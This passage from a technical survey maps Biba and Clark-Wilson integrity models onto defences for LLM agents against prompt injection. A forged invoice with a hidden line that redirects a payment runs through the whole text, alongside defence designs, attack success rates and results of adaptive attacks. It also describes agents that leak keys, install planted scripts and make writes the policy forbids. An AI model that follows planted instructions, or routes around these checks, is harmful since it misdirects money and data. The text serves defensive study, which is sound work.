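2. FIDES shows the model the trusted fields. It moves untrusted ones into variables, so in place of an email's body the model sees only a name such as `#read_emails_0.body`. The conversation stays trusted.
3. The model can use that name as an argument in a later tool call. FIDES replaces it with the hidden value, and the value keeps its label.
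4. If the model needs a fact from the hidden text, it asks a quarantined model, as in Willison's design. The answer goes into another variable and is untrusted too.
5. Before the tool runs, the policy engine checks two things separately: the label on the decision to make the call, and the label on each argument.
6. The model may also open a variable and read it, but then its context becomes untrusted, as in the plain agent.

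The FIDES planner sees trusted results as it goes and can revise its plan, whereas the CaMeL planner writes its program before seeing any data.

For the €4,800 invoice, the email goes into variables and the planner's context stays trusted. The planner might then have the quarantined model find the supplier's name, and use it to look up the bank account in the master file. A tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so the account number is untrusted even though it comes from the company's own file. The label is correct, because a stranger chose the supplier. If the clerk names the supplier in the request, the planner can use that name instead, and the account number is trusted. The planner can take the amount from the purchase order. The payment then passes the check, and nothing from the email has affected it.

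FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the invoice quotes the right purchase order. A policy may let a trusted decision depend on that answer, since one bit is too small to carry an instruction. The attacker may still make the answer wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested the agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but without the limited answers, which they found unnecessary for most of its tasks. With no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and removed the incorrect ones. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

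| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows the drawback of a simple low-water mark. Travel tasks did not have this drawback because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse than the plain agent on these tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the plain agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

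The policy caused many of the remaining failures in banking by design. The user asks the agent to read an untrusted file and do what it says, and the policy blocks the transfer. In one Slack task, the planner lost its trusted status by fetching a list of channels it did not need. This is the accidental self-sabotage that Biba described.

The result of zero successful attacks is better evidence about enforcement than about labelling, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know the attacks in advance when it decides which fields strangers can write to.

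### Recovering from a fall

FIDES delays the fall in trust, but an agent that reads untrusted text still cannot regain it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) aims to give the agent ways to recover. Its labels consist of a trust level and a set of people who may read the data. New data can only leave the label unchanged, lower the trust level or shrink the set. The paper proves that once the monitor has blocked a call because trust is too low, no further reading can unblock it. With two trust levels, reading one web page is enough to cause the block.

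APPA therefore checks each call before it runs, using the label the agent would have afterward. It checks again when the result arrives, in case the tool returned something its description had not declared. If APPA checked only the agent's label from before the call, a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step could send the email. The early check also lets the agent learn that a read would lower its label while it can still choose another approach.

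When APPA blocks a call, it lists the ways the agent can proceed. An approved authority (a person, a fixed rule or another model) can allow that exact call once. The label stays low, so the next payment needs its own approval. A program the company has registered for the purpose can clean the data, for example by removing secrets. If an earlier step is missing, such as a manager's sign-off, the agent can complete that step.

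The agent can keep its label from falling by reading in a child branch, which is a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy starts with the parent's label, because a fresh top label would let it release confidential text that the parent had already read. Before the child reads anything, the parent fixes the form of the answer, which may contain yes-or-no values, bounded numbers and choices from a list, but no free text. The child then reads the untrusted material, fills in the form and ends, and the parent sees only the form.

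For the invoice, the form could have fields for only the purchase order number and the amount, so the false bank details could not get through. But the child might still report €48,000 if the limits allowed it. APPA checks only whether the answer fits the form, and the company decides whether to trust the values. If the company does not trust them, they come back untrusted, and the parent's trust level falls when it accepts them.

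Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office tasks, it completed 87% to 91%. With Luna, that share fell to 35.0% when the researchers removed the suggested routes and to 56.5% when they removed the child branches. Attacks still failed in both cases, so APPA's security comes from its blocking, and the recovery routes account for much of the completed work.

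On Bench-Corp, two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. This comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and did not include some of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. On AgentThreatBench, the other benchmark, one version of FIDES beat APPA on the memory tasks with every model. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current leading models already resist its attacks without any defence. The 1,320 runs also repeat a few dozen task designs, so they cover much less variety than 1,320 different tasks would.

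### Memory that outlives the session

Starting a new conversation restores an agent's level, which is safe as long as the agent forgets what it read. If it keeps notes without labels, the restart erases the record that it read untrusted content, which makes possible the delayed attack that SPA guards against.

In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose labelling everything an agent remembers, such as its summary of a forged invoice, whereas SPA covers only saved results. Each piece of memory has four labels, which record its owner, the tasks that may use it, its sources and its authority, meaning what it may justify. Web pages and tool results get the lowest authority, and the user's own messages get the highest.

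Anything the agent derives from several sources takes the lowest authority among them, a rule Hu and colleagues identify as Biba's low-water mark. They also count the model itself as a source with the lowest authority, so an account number the model made up has no more authority than one from a stranger. This closes the gap described in the Purdue notes. It also means nothing the agent writes, however accurate, can justify a payment until the owner approves it.

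ClawMMU would check labels at four points:

- When the invoice enters the context, it gets the lowest authority.
- When the agent saves a summary, the summary inherits that authority.
- When the summary returns from storage, ClawMMU checks whether the owner has since revoked any of its sources.
- When the agent tries to pay, ClawMMU traces the payee's account to the invoice and blocks the payment unless the owner approves it.

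The third check lets the company revoke a source even after other data has been derived from it. Each source has a counter, and anything derived from the source stores the counter's value at the time. If the company discovers that the invoice was forged and revokes it, the counter goes from 0 to 1. The old summary still has a 0, so ClawMMU no longer accepts its stored label. The company does not have to find every copy of the summary. Current counters are stored separately from the agent's backups, so restoring an old backup does not make the summary valid again. These labels identify the sources, whereas Biba's audit policy could show only the lowest level that had reached an object.

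The last check covers the arguments of a call but not the model's decision to make it, because the reasons for that decision could come from anything in the model's context. A misled agent could still pay a genuine supplier at the wrong time. A stricter rule covers standing permissions, such as one to pay the rent every month. They apply only if the context contains no untrusted text, so an agent that had opened one email would need the owner's approval to pay the rent.

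Hu and colleagues have not yet built ClawMMU, but they plan to measure how many attacks it stops and how often it interrupts the owner. Somebody also has to mark which arguments of each tool need checking, and Hu and colleagues consider a wrong mark the main remaining risk. Revoking a source does not reverse payments the agent has already made.

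## Ring policy: programs trusted to filter what they read

Biba's ring policy keeps the fixed levels of strict integrity but puts no limit on reading. Two of the three axioms remain:

- A subject *s* may modify an object *o* only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*.
- A subject *s₁* may invoke a subject *s₂* only if *il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)*.

Any subject may read any object, and its level stays the same afterwards. The policy stops direct attacks but does nothing about indirect ones.

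The theorem about information transfer paths no longer holds, because its proof needed both the reading rule and the writing rule, and the ring policy drops the reading rule. The writing rule still keeps the last object in a path at or below the level of the subject that wrote to it, but it doesn't restrict where the data came from. A top-level program may therefore read a stranger's email and copy it into the payment ledger.

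Biba accepted this weaker protection because it made the system much more flexible. In the MITRE report, he made each program responsible for checking what it reads, and added that "program verification (of some form)" must ensure that bad input does not corrupt the data the program can change. Somebody therefore has to examine every trusted program that reads untrusted data, whereas under strict integrity the reference monitor protects trusted data even from a badly written program.

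### Multics and Windows

Biba named the policy after a feature of the Multics hardware, which divided the memory available to each process into eight rings, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 7 (the least). Each object had a read limit and a write limit, and a procedure could read or write it only from a ring numbered at or below the relevant limit. A procedure in ring 0 could therefore read anything the outer rings had written.

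The hardware allowed more than Biba's second axiom did, because a procedure in an outer ring could call an inner one if the inner one accepted calls from that ring. Ordinary programs asked the operating system for services this way. Each request included parameters, such as a file name, that the less trusted caller had written and the system had to read, so the system had to check them itself. Biba thought this was manageable because there were only eight rings and the programs in the inner ones rarely changed, so their builders could prove how those programs behaved. He also noted that rings could protect a program from its caller, or a caller from the program it called, but not both at once.

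Windows has had a similar policy, Mandatory Integrity Control, since Windows Vista. It gives processes and files a low, medium, high or system level, and by default it blocks writing to a higher level but not reading from a lower one. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Vista ran at the low level by default. An attacker who took over the browser should have been unable to change system files or anything else at a higher level.

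The policy helps much less when a medium-level word processor opens a stranger's document, because the word processor keeps its level. Windows is stricter about code. If a user starts a program from a file with a low label, the new process also runs at the low level. An AI agent may treat a document's text as instructions, so for an agent the distinction between code and documents no longer holds.

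### The ordinary agent

An agent without a system such as CaMeL or FIDES usually runs under the ring policy. The company could put its invoice agent at the top level, where it can read every email, change the supplier master file and make payments. When the €4,800 invoice arrives with its hidden line about a new bank account, both axioms allow the agent to read the line and write the new number into the master file. The only protection is the model's training to ignore planted instructions, which replaces the input checks Biba expected a programmer to write.

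The main argument for accepting this is that the agent can do more. FIDES and CaMeL both failed at many tasks that an agent without checks could complete. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can run any code it writes, it can sort and filter the records however the user likes, but it can also invent a record and save it. If its only tool fetches a record and saves it in one step, it cannot invent anything, but it has to look through the records one by one to find the earliest. Zhou and colleagues propose an automatic check on the agent's code to avoid having to choose between these designs.

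Companies also already trust people to filter what they read. An accounts clerk reads all the incoming mail and can still make payments, even though fraudsters sometimes deceive clerks. But clerks differ from one another, whereas many companies may use the same model, so an attack that works on one company's agent may well work on others.

The second argument is that models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Its strength depends on how researchers measured that resistance.

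### Twelve defences that failed

Narisetty and colleagues call defences "in-band" if they work inside the model or on the text it reads. Some train the model to resist injections or to rank the user's instructions above those in documents. Others mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Still others use a separate model to detect injections, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

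In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences of this kind with adaptive attacks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but in these tests most failed more than 90% of the time. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against marking the text and against repeating the request, and 96% of the time against a model trained to resist. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

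Some defences were weaker than their benchmark results suggested, even against attacks not adapted to them. One detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another test set. These results are from older models, so they do not predict how often attacks on current models would succeed.

Narisetty and colleagues also argue that the weakness is structural. Parameterised queries solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of a database command before adding the user's text, so the database can't treat that text as part of the command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. The authors conclude that in-band defences cannot offer a guarantee, though they may still stop many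 attacks.

### What repeated attempts add

A success rate for one attempt can be misleading because an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 2025 model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the Opus figures to coding tests, but Anthropic's system card, the test report it publishes with a model, covers Gray Swan's benchmark and the coding tests separately.

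If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds would be

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is slightly lower at ten and far lower at a hundred, so the attempts were not independent trials with equal chances. The most likely reason is that some cases were easier to break than others and were broken early. Of the cases that survived ten attempts, about 44% were broken in the next ninety, or only 0.65% per attempt.

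An attacker who keeps trying therefore won't necessarily succeed, and the success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the risk from a hundred attempts. But the same pattern suggests that a model's weak spots are stable. A forged invoice that gets through once is more likely than average to get through again, at the same company or at another that uses the same agent. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts.

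### How far the rates have fallen

These results come from tests of Anthropic's models. The tests differ, so only rows with the same test are directly comparable.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63.0% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
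| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Older benchmark, regraded | 0.1% | near zero at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |

The second row comes from VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 system card. Extra safeguards only reduced the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. But in a constrained coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts, even without the safeguards. A company can't assume that a rate measured in one kind of work applies to another.

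The figures in the third row come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. A companion page, *Gray Swan*, adds that Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors in the benchmark, which may account for part of the change from Opus 4.5. By the time of Opus 5, Claude models resisted nearly all of the older benchmark's attacks. TechFeed describes the replacement benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

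A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, about 3.0% of attacks would succeed within fifteen attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Repetition still raises the risk about tenfold, but from a much lower starting point. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a web browser. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found this resistance more exciting than any of the model's capability scores.

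OpenAI's models have improved too, but they resist instructions in documents less well than instructions typed by a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found this gap in the company's own results for GPT-5.6. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 2.9% of attacks therefore succeeded when they arrived in outside material, as a forged invoice would.

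### Independent tests

Developers choose which of their results to publish, so outside tests are a useful check. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several developers and government institutes, participants tried to take over an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model sometimes failed. Secrecy matters in the invoice example because a clerk who receives a normal-looking summary has no reason to check where the money went. The competition's full account (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so these developers saw the failures directly.

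*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, includes models from late 2026. It adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor had found in real systems, and they aim to steal data, install ransomware or change systems without permission.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
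| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The margins of error are about four percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, so the test does not show which of those three resists attacks best. Attack success rates fell sharply between generations, from 33.3% to 7.6% for OpenAI's models and from 91.4% to 33.3% for Grok. The choice of test also matters a lot, since attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 10.0% of the time here but 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and set out to build a test that leading models would fail, so its rates may be higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve.

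Attackers with time and skill may still do better than the attacks in any of these tests. Anthropic says human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do, and it treats prompt injection as an open research problem. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### A low rate on a payment account

Whether 0.2% is low enough depends on how many attempts the agent faces and how much damage each success does. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and the fraud campaign that Microsoft described used over a million of them. If a million emails each reached a different agent and succeeded 0.2% of the time, about 2,000 would work. Most criminals' attacks would probably succeed less often than those chosen for a benchmark, but each success could cost a company thousands of euros. A company could tolerate the same rate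 much more easily in an agent that only summarises invoices for a clerk.

The rates also come from samples of attacks, whereas Biba wanted verification to establish how a program would behave on input nobody had tried. They mostly measure whether a model follows planted instructions, which is only part of the checking that the ring policy leaves to the program. A model that ignores every planted instruction could still accept a false account number and send money to it, unless the model or an outside check compares the number with the supplier master file.

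## Well-formed transactions: data changed only by certified procedures

Biba's policies control which programs may write to the payment ledger, but not what those programs write there. Clark and Wilson thought a business needed more, because fraud and error often come from people who have permission to use the accounts. They wanted to stop any user, even an authorised one, from changing data in a way that lost the company's assets or corrupted its records.

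Clark and Wilson took their method from bookkeeping. A clerk who uses double entry records every payment in two places, so a wrong figure in one puts the books out of balance. Clark and Wilson called this a well-formed transaction, a change that people can make only in constrained ways that keep the data valid. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints their 1987 paper, along with their comments and the findings of a workshop where 38 specialists examined the model.

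### Four terms and nine rules

The model has four basic terms:

- A constrained data item (CDI) is data that only certified procedures may change, such as the payment ledger or the supplier master file.
- An unconstrained data item (UDI) is data that anyone may have written in any way, such as typed input or an incoming email.
- A transformation procedure (TP) is a certified program that takes CDIs from one valid state to another. Each TP implements a well-formed transaction.
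- An integrity verification procedure (IVP) checks whether all the CDIs are in a valid state. Balancing the books is an example.

The organisation decides what counts as valid. The rules are either certification rules (C1 to C5), which require responsible people to judge whether something is correct, or enforcement rules (E1 to E4), which the computer applies by itself.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
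| C1 | Every IVP must correctly establish that all CDIs are in a valid state when it runs. |
| C2 | Every TP must take CDIs from one valid state to another, and the security officer must list the sets of CDIs it may work on. |
| C3 | The permissions listed under E2 must separate duties properly. |
| C4 | Every TP must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
| C5 | A TP that takes in a UDI must turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever it contains. |
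| E1 | The system must let only TPs change CDIs, and only the CDIs listed for that TP. |
| E2 | The system must keep a list of which user may run which TP on which CDIs, and allow nothing else. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP. |
| E4 | Only people with authority to certify may change these lists, and they may not run what they certify. |

C1, C2 and E1 keep the data consistent with each other, while the other six rules deal with users, logs and outside input.

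C2 is the most demanding of the three because somebody has to establish that a program gives a valid result from every valid starting point, which Clark and Wilson expected to be mostly manual work. Certification also covers only particular data. An entry such as (`pay_supplier`, (bank account, supplier balances)) means that a reviewer has approved the program for those two items, so it may not operate on the payroll.

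E1 needs a reference monitor because a certified program doesn't protect data if people can bypass it. The workshop's example was "superzapping", an attack in which someone edits stored data directly with a system utility. An AI agent that can run its own database commands can do the same, however well written its payment tool is.

C1 is hard to meet literally in a busy company, where some transaction is nearly always under way. The workshop's group on auditing proposed requiring only that every CDI have IVPs that confirm its validity at some defined point in time.

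### Paying €4,800 by double entry

Suppose the company has €20,000 in the bank and owes €4,800 to one supplier and €3,000 to another. The remaining €12,200 belongs to the owners. The books balance if the money in the bank equals what the company owes plus the owners' share. The table shows the books before the €4,800 payment and after running each of two versions of the payment program.

| | Before | Correct program | Faulty program |
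|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | €20,000 | €15,200 | €15,200 |
| Owed to suppliers | €7,800 | €3,000 | €7,800 |
| Owners' share | €12,200 | €12,200 | €12,200 |
| Balance check | 20,000 = 20,000 | 15,200 = 15,200 | 15,200 ≠ 20,000 |

The faulty program deducts the money from the bank account, then looks up the supplier's balance and stops if it can't find the supplier. Usually the lookup works and the books balance. The program still fails certification because C2 covers every valid starting state, including those where the supplier record is missing. A corrected version would find the record before changing anything, then update both balances or neither.

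The balance check does not stop the attack on the invoice agent. If the hidden text causes the agent to send €4,800 to a stranger's account, the bank balance and the supplier's balance still fall by €4,800. The company can fix this by adding a condition, such as that every payment in the ledger went to the account listed for that supplier in the master file. A payment program that takes the account number from an email would then fail certification.

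### Why the data stay valid

Clark and Wilson argued that their rules keep the data valid however many transactions take place. The argument works like mathematical induction. Let *V* be the set of valid states and *s₀* the state of the CDIs at the start:

1. An IVP confirms that *s₀* is in *V*. C1 makes that result reliable.
2. Under E1, only a TP can change the CDIs, so the next state *s₁* is the result of running some TP on *s₀*.
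3. Under C2, that TP takes every state in *V* to another state in *V*, so *s₁* is in *V*.
4. The same reasoning applies to *s₂* and to every later state.

In their comments after the workshop, Clark and Wilson pointed out that a system could start with no data, and so with no corrupted data, and would then formally need almost no IVP. They kept the IVP as a practical cross-check, like an annual balancing of the books, in case something else had gone wrong.

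The argument holds only if reviewers have judged every TP correctly, so it depends much more on people than Biba's theorem does. But unlike Biba's theorem, it can rule out mistakes by authorised programs.

The argument also holds only if TPs run one at a time, because the data may be invalid while a TP is halfway through. If the company pays both suppliers at once, both programs may read the bank balance as €20,000. One subtracts €4,800 and writes €15,200, then the other subtracts €3,000 and writes €17,000. Both debts are gone from the books, but the recorded bank balance is €4,800 too high. Each program would have been correct alone. Database systems prevent this by ensuring the same result as if the programs had run one after another in some order.

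Some of the workshop's participants had "serious doubts" about whether the argument worked beyond "toy systems". They thought it was especially hard to show that a group of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. The logic is sound as long as *V* stays the same, but it's hard to write a *V* that covers everything a large business cares about. For example, a company may want to pay only after the goods arrive, although paying early also leaves the books balanced. Clark and Wilson conceded that the model could capture such rules only if each TP checked a stored record of earlier steps, which hides the policy inside the programs.

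The rules also provide no way to repair invalid data, because C2 covers only what a TP does when it starts from valid data. One of the workshop's groups concluded that the model may need correcting procedures.

### Tools that accept any valid call

An agent's tools resemble TPs in that the agent requests a named operation and ordinary software carries it out. In software, a "well-formed" call usually means only that the arguments have the right format, but Clark and Wilson used the term for a change that keeps the data valid.

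τ-bench shows the difference. In this benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools that read and change a database, and it has a written policy to follow. In the airline part, the tool for cancelling a reservation may check only that the reservation exists. If the policy forbids the cancellation because of the type of fare, the tool still carries it out. Compliance therefore depends on the model remembering and applying the policy before every write.

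*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and attempted each of 50 airline tasks five times. About 70% of attempts failed. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error, so an operator reading the record of the conversation might see nothing wrong.

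The researchers then put gates in front of the tools. A gate is a deterministic check outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed action. Each of theirs is a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". It can't change the database, and it doesn't call a model. They used four:

- one blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid
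- one blocks baggage changes that get the free allowance wrong
- one blocks changes to the number of passengers
- one blocks writes to a record that the agent has not yet read

When a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason, so it can try something else.

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, average success | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with 15 new attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
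| GPT-4o mini, chance that five attempts at a task all succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, average success | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-5.2 result comes from a single batch of runs, with a margin of error from almost no gain to about 21 percentage points. The gates intervened in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 attempts, which shows that a much stronger model still tried to make forbidden writes. Newer models may do so less often.

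The benefit came almost entirely from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the airline's records, not what the customer says. The baggage gate was right in only two of its 42 blocks. Somebody has to certify a gate like any other program, and these results show how much can depend on that certification.

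Gates are also less widely useful than the overall figures might suggest. When Reddy and colleagues tried them on a few retail tasks, where the tools already check most conditions, success fell slightly, mainly because of an error in a gate. In one airline task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted way to finish. Gates can enforce only rules that a program can check using the database and the tool call's arguments. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones.

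A permissive tool and a correct gate together come close to a TP for the rule the gate covers. For the €4,800 invoice, the gate would compare the account number in the payment call with the one in the master file, and the amount with the purchase order. The company should not copy the part of the study's design that let a call go ahead if the gate crashed.

### Committing a whole task at once

A gate checks one call at a time, but some harm appears only when calls are combined. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a computer fault. It reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarises them, and sends the summary to a team channel. Each step looks routine, but together they may publish the key.

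Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction, in three phases:

1. While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a separate copy. It places outgoing messages and requests in an outbox without sending them, and records which results each action drew on.
2. At the end, it checks the task against nine conditions, called invariants. For example, nothing derived from a secret may reach an unauthorised destination, and untrusted input may not justify a change to sensitive data unless the policy allows it.
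3. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all of them. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. Because the researchers designed both the workflows and the imitations, the test shows that the invariants work on the risks they describe, but it doesn't show that they cover most risks a company would face. Cordon did not reduce success on two ordinary benchmarks, and undoing a failed step took about four milliseconds.

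Clark and Wilson wanted to shift as much work as possible from certification to enforcement, because certification is complex, error-prone and must be repeated after every program change. Cordon moves in that direction by checking what the agent has done before the changes take effect, instead of requiring someone to certify in advance how it will carry out a task. But Cordon's invariants cover how information and permissions move through a task, and none of them requires the company's books to balance, so the company would have to write that check itself.

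The check before a commit may also be much weaker than an invariant. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts the four properties that databases guarantee for transactions: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (valid results), isolation (no interference between simultaneous transactions) and durability (permanence once committed). Its data-analysis agent works in cycles of exploring, running code and validating. It keeps only results that pass validation, and otherwise discards the attempt and tries again.

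Validation combines error messages, a model's review of the work and a measure of confidence. To measure confidence, a small model estimates how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence the agent gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the code is probably not based on it, and the agent tries again. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running the same model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gain was smaller, from 74.2% to 77.4%.

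Part of the benefit seems to come from discarding failed attempts cleanly. When Sun and colleagues let them affect later steps, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. But the induction argument does not apply, because an invalid result can receive a passing confidence score. If each commit had an independent 1% chance of being invalid, the chance that 100 commits were all valid would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That may be acceptable for a data analysis that someone will read, but not for a ledger.

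### Holding an action until more is known

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, place their monitor outside the virtual machine in which the agent runs. Every file change and network request has to pass through it, including those from scripts that the agent writes itself, so it meets the completeness requirement of E1 better than a check on declared tools does. The monitor has three possible responses:

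- It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source and any sensitive data in it may go to that destination.
- It refuses an action that an explicit rule forbids.
- It defers everything else.

Kairos defers a file change by applying it to a copy that only the agent sees. It holds back a request that would change something elsewhere, such as a payment, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page, Kairos has to decide at once. Deferred actions go to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a person or another model that sees the user's request and what the agent has done so far.

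The advantage is that later events may reveal an attack. In the researchers' example, a guide on the web tells a coding agent to install a small script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Kairos holds the script. At the next save, the script runs and tries to send away a private key. Kairos refuses that request and, given this evidence, the oracle discards the script too.

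On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the monitor instead refused every action it would have deferred, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks, so deferral makes the strict policy usable. Because these tests used simulated tools, Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to the tool calls and did not test the virtual machine boundary against attacks.

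The agent did worse on open-ended work. On AgentDyn, where tasks require a change of plan, it completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without protection. Its success rate fell further when it had to continue past more than one held action, presumably because later steps needed results that didn't exist yet. In a test with adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini, 8.8% succeeded against Kairos and 52.4% against an unprotected agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to do what a document asks, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. Paying a bill is a similar task, so a payment needs a firm rule about the account number and shouldn't depend on the oracle's judgement.

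### Actions that nobody can undo

A database can cancel an unfinished transaction because it controls all the data, but a company can't cancel an email that a supplier has already read and may be unable to recover a payment. Long-running systems often use compensation, which pairs each step with an action that reverses it, such as a refund for a purchase. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, an agent system in which a language model writes these reversing actions in advance and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. This helps with a hotel booking, but no action can reverse a message that has revealed a secret.

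*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can reverse or delay them. The system performs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It delays actions it can buffer, such as changes to local files. It holds irreversible ones, including emails and bank transfers, until the whole transaction commits. In a test with emails, Atomix sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones.

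Atomix also handles serial execution, which is harder for agents than for ordinary programs. An agent may read a balance, plan for a minute and then write, and a lock on each call doesn't protect the data between calls. Atomix numbers the transactions and lets each one commit only when no earlier work on the same data can still arrive. If an earlier transaction has changed something that a later one read, Atomix cancels the later one so it can start again.

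These protections depend on every tool being classified correctly. If an integrator marks a bank transfer as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately. Even with correct labels, Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. In a transaction with a payment and a confirmation email, the payment may go through and the email fail. Atomix reports such cases to an operator.

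Clark and Wilson's workshop suggested setting a system's boundary by whether transactions can be reversed. Inside the boundary, any transaction can be reversed by another to prevent a loss, so the system has to catch errors before they cross the boundary. For the invoice agent, the boundary is the bank transfer. If the company later finds that it paid a stranger €4,800, its accountant can make the ledger valid again by recording that the money is missing and that the company still owes the supplier, but this doesn't recover the money.

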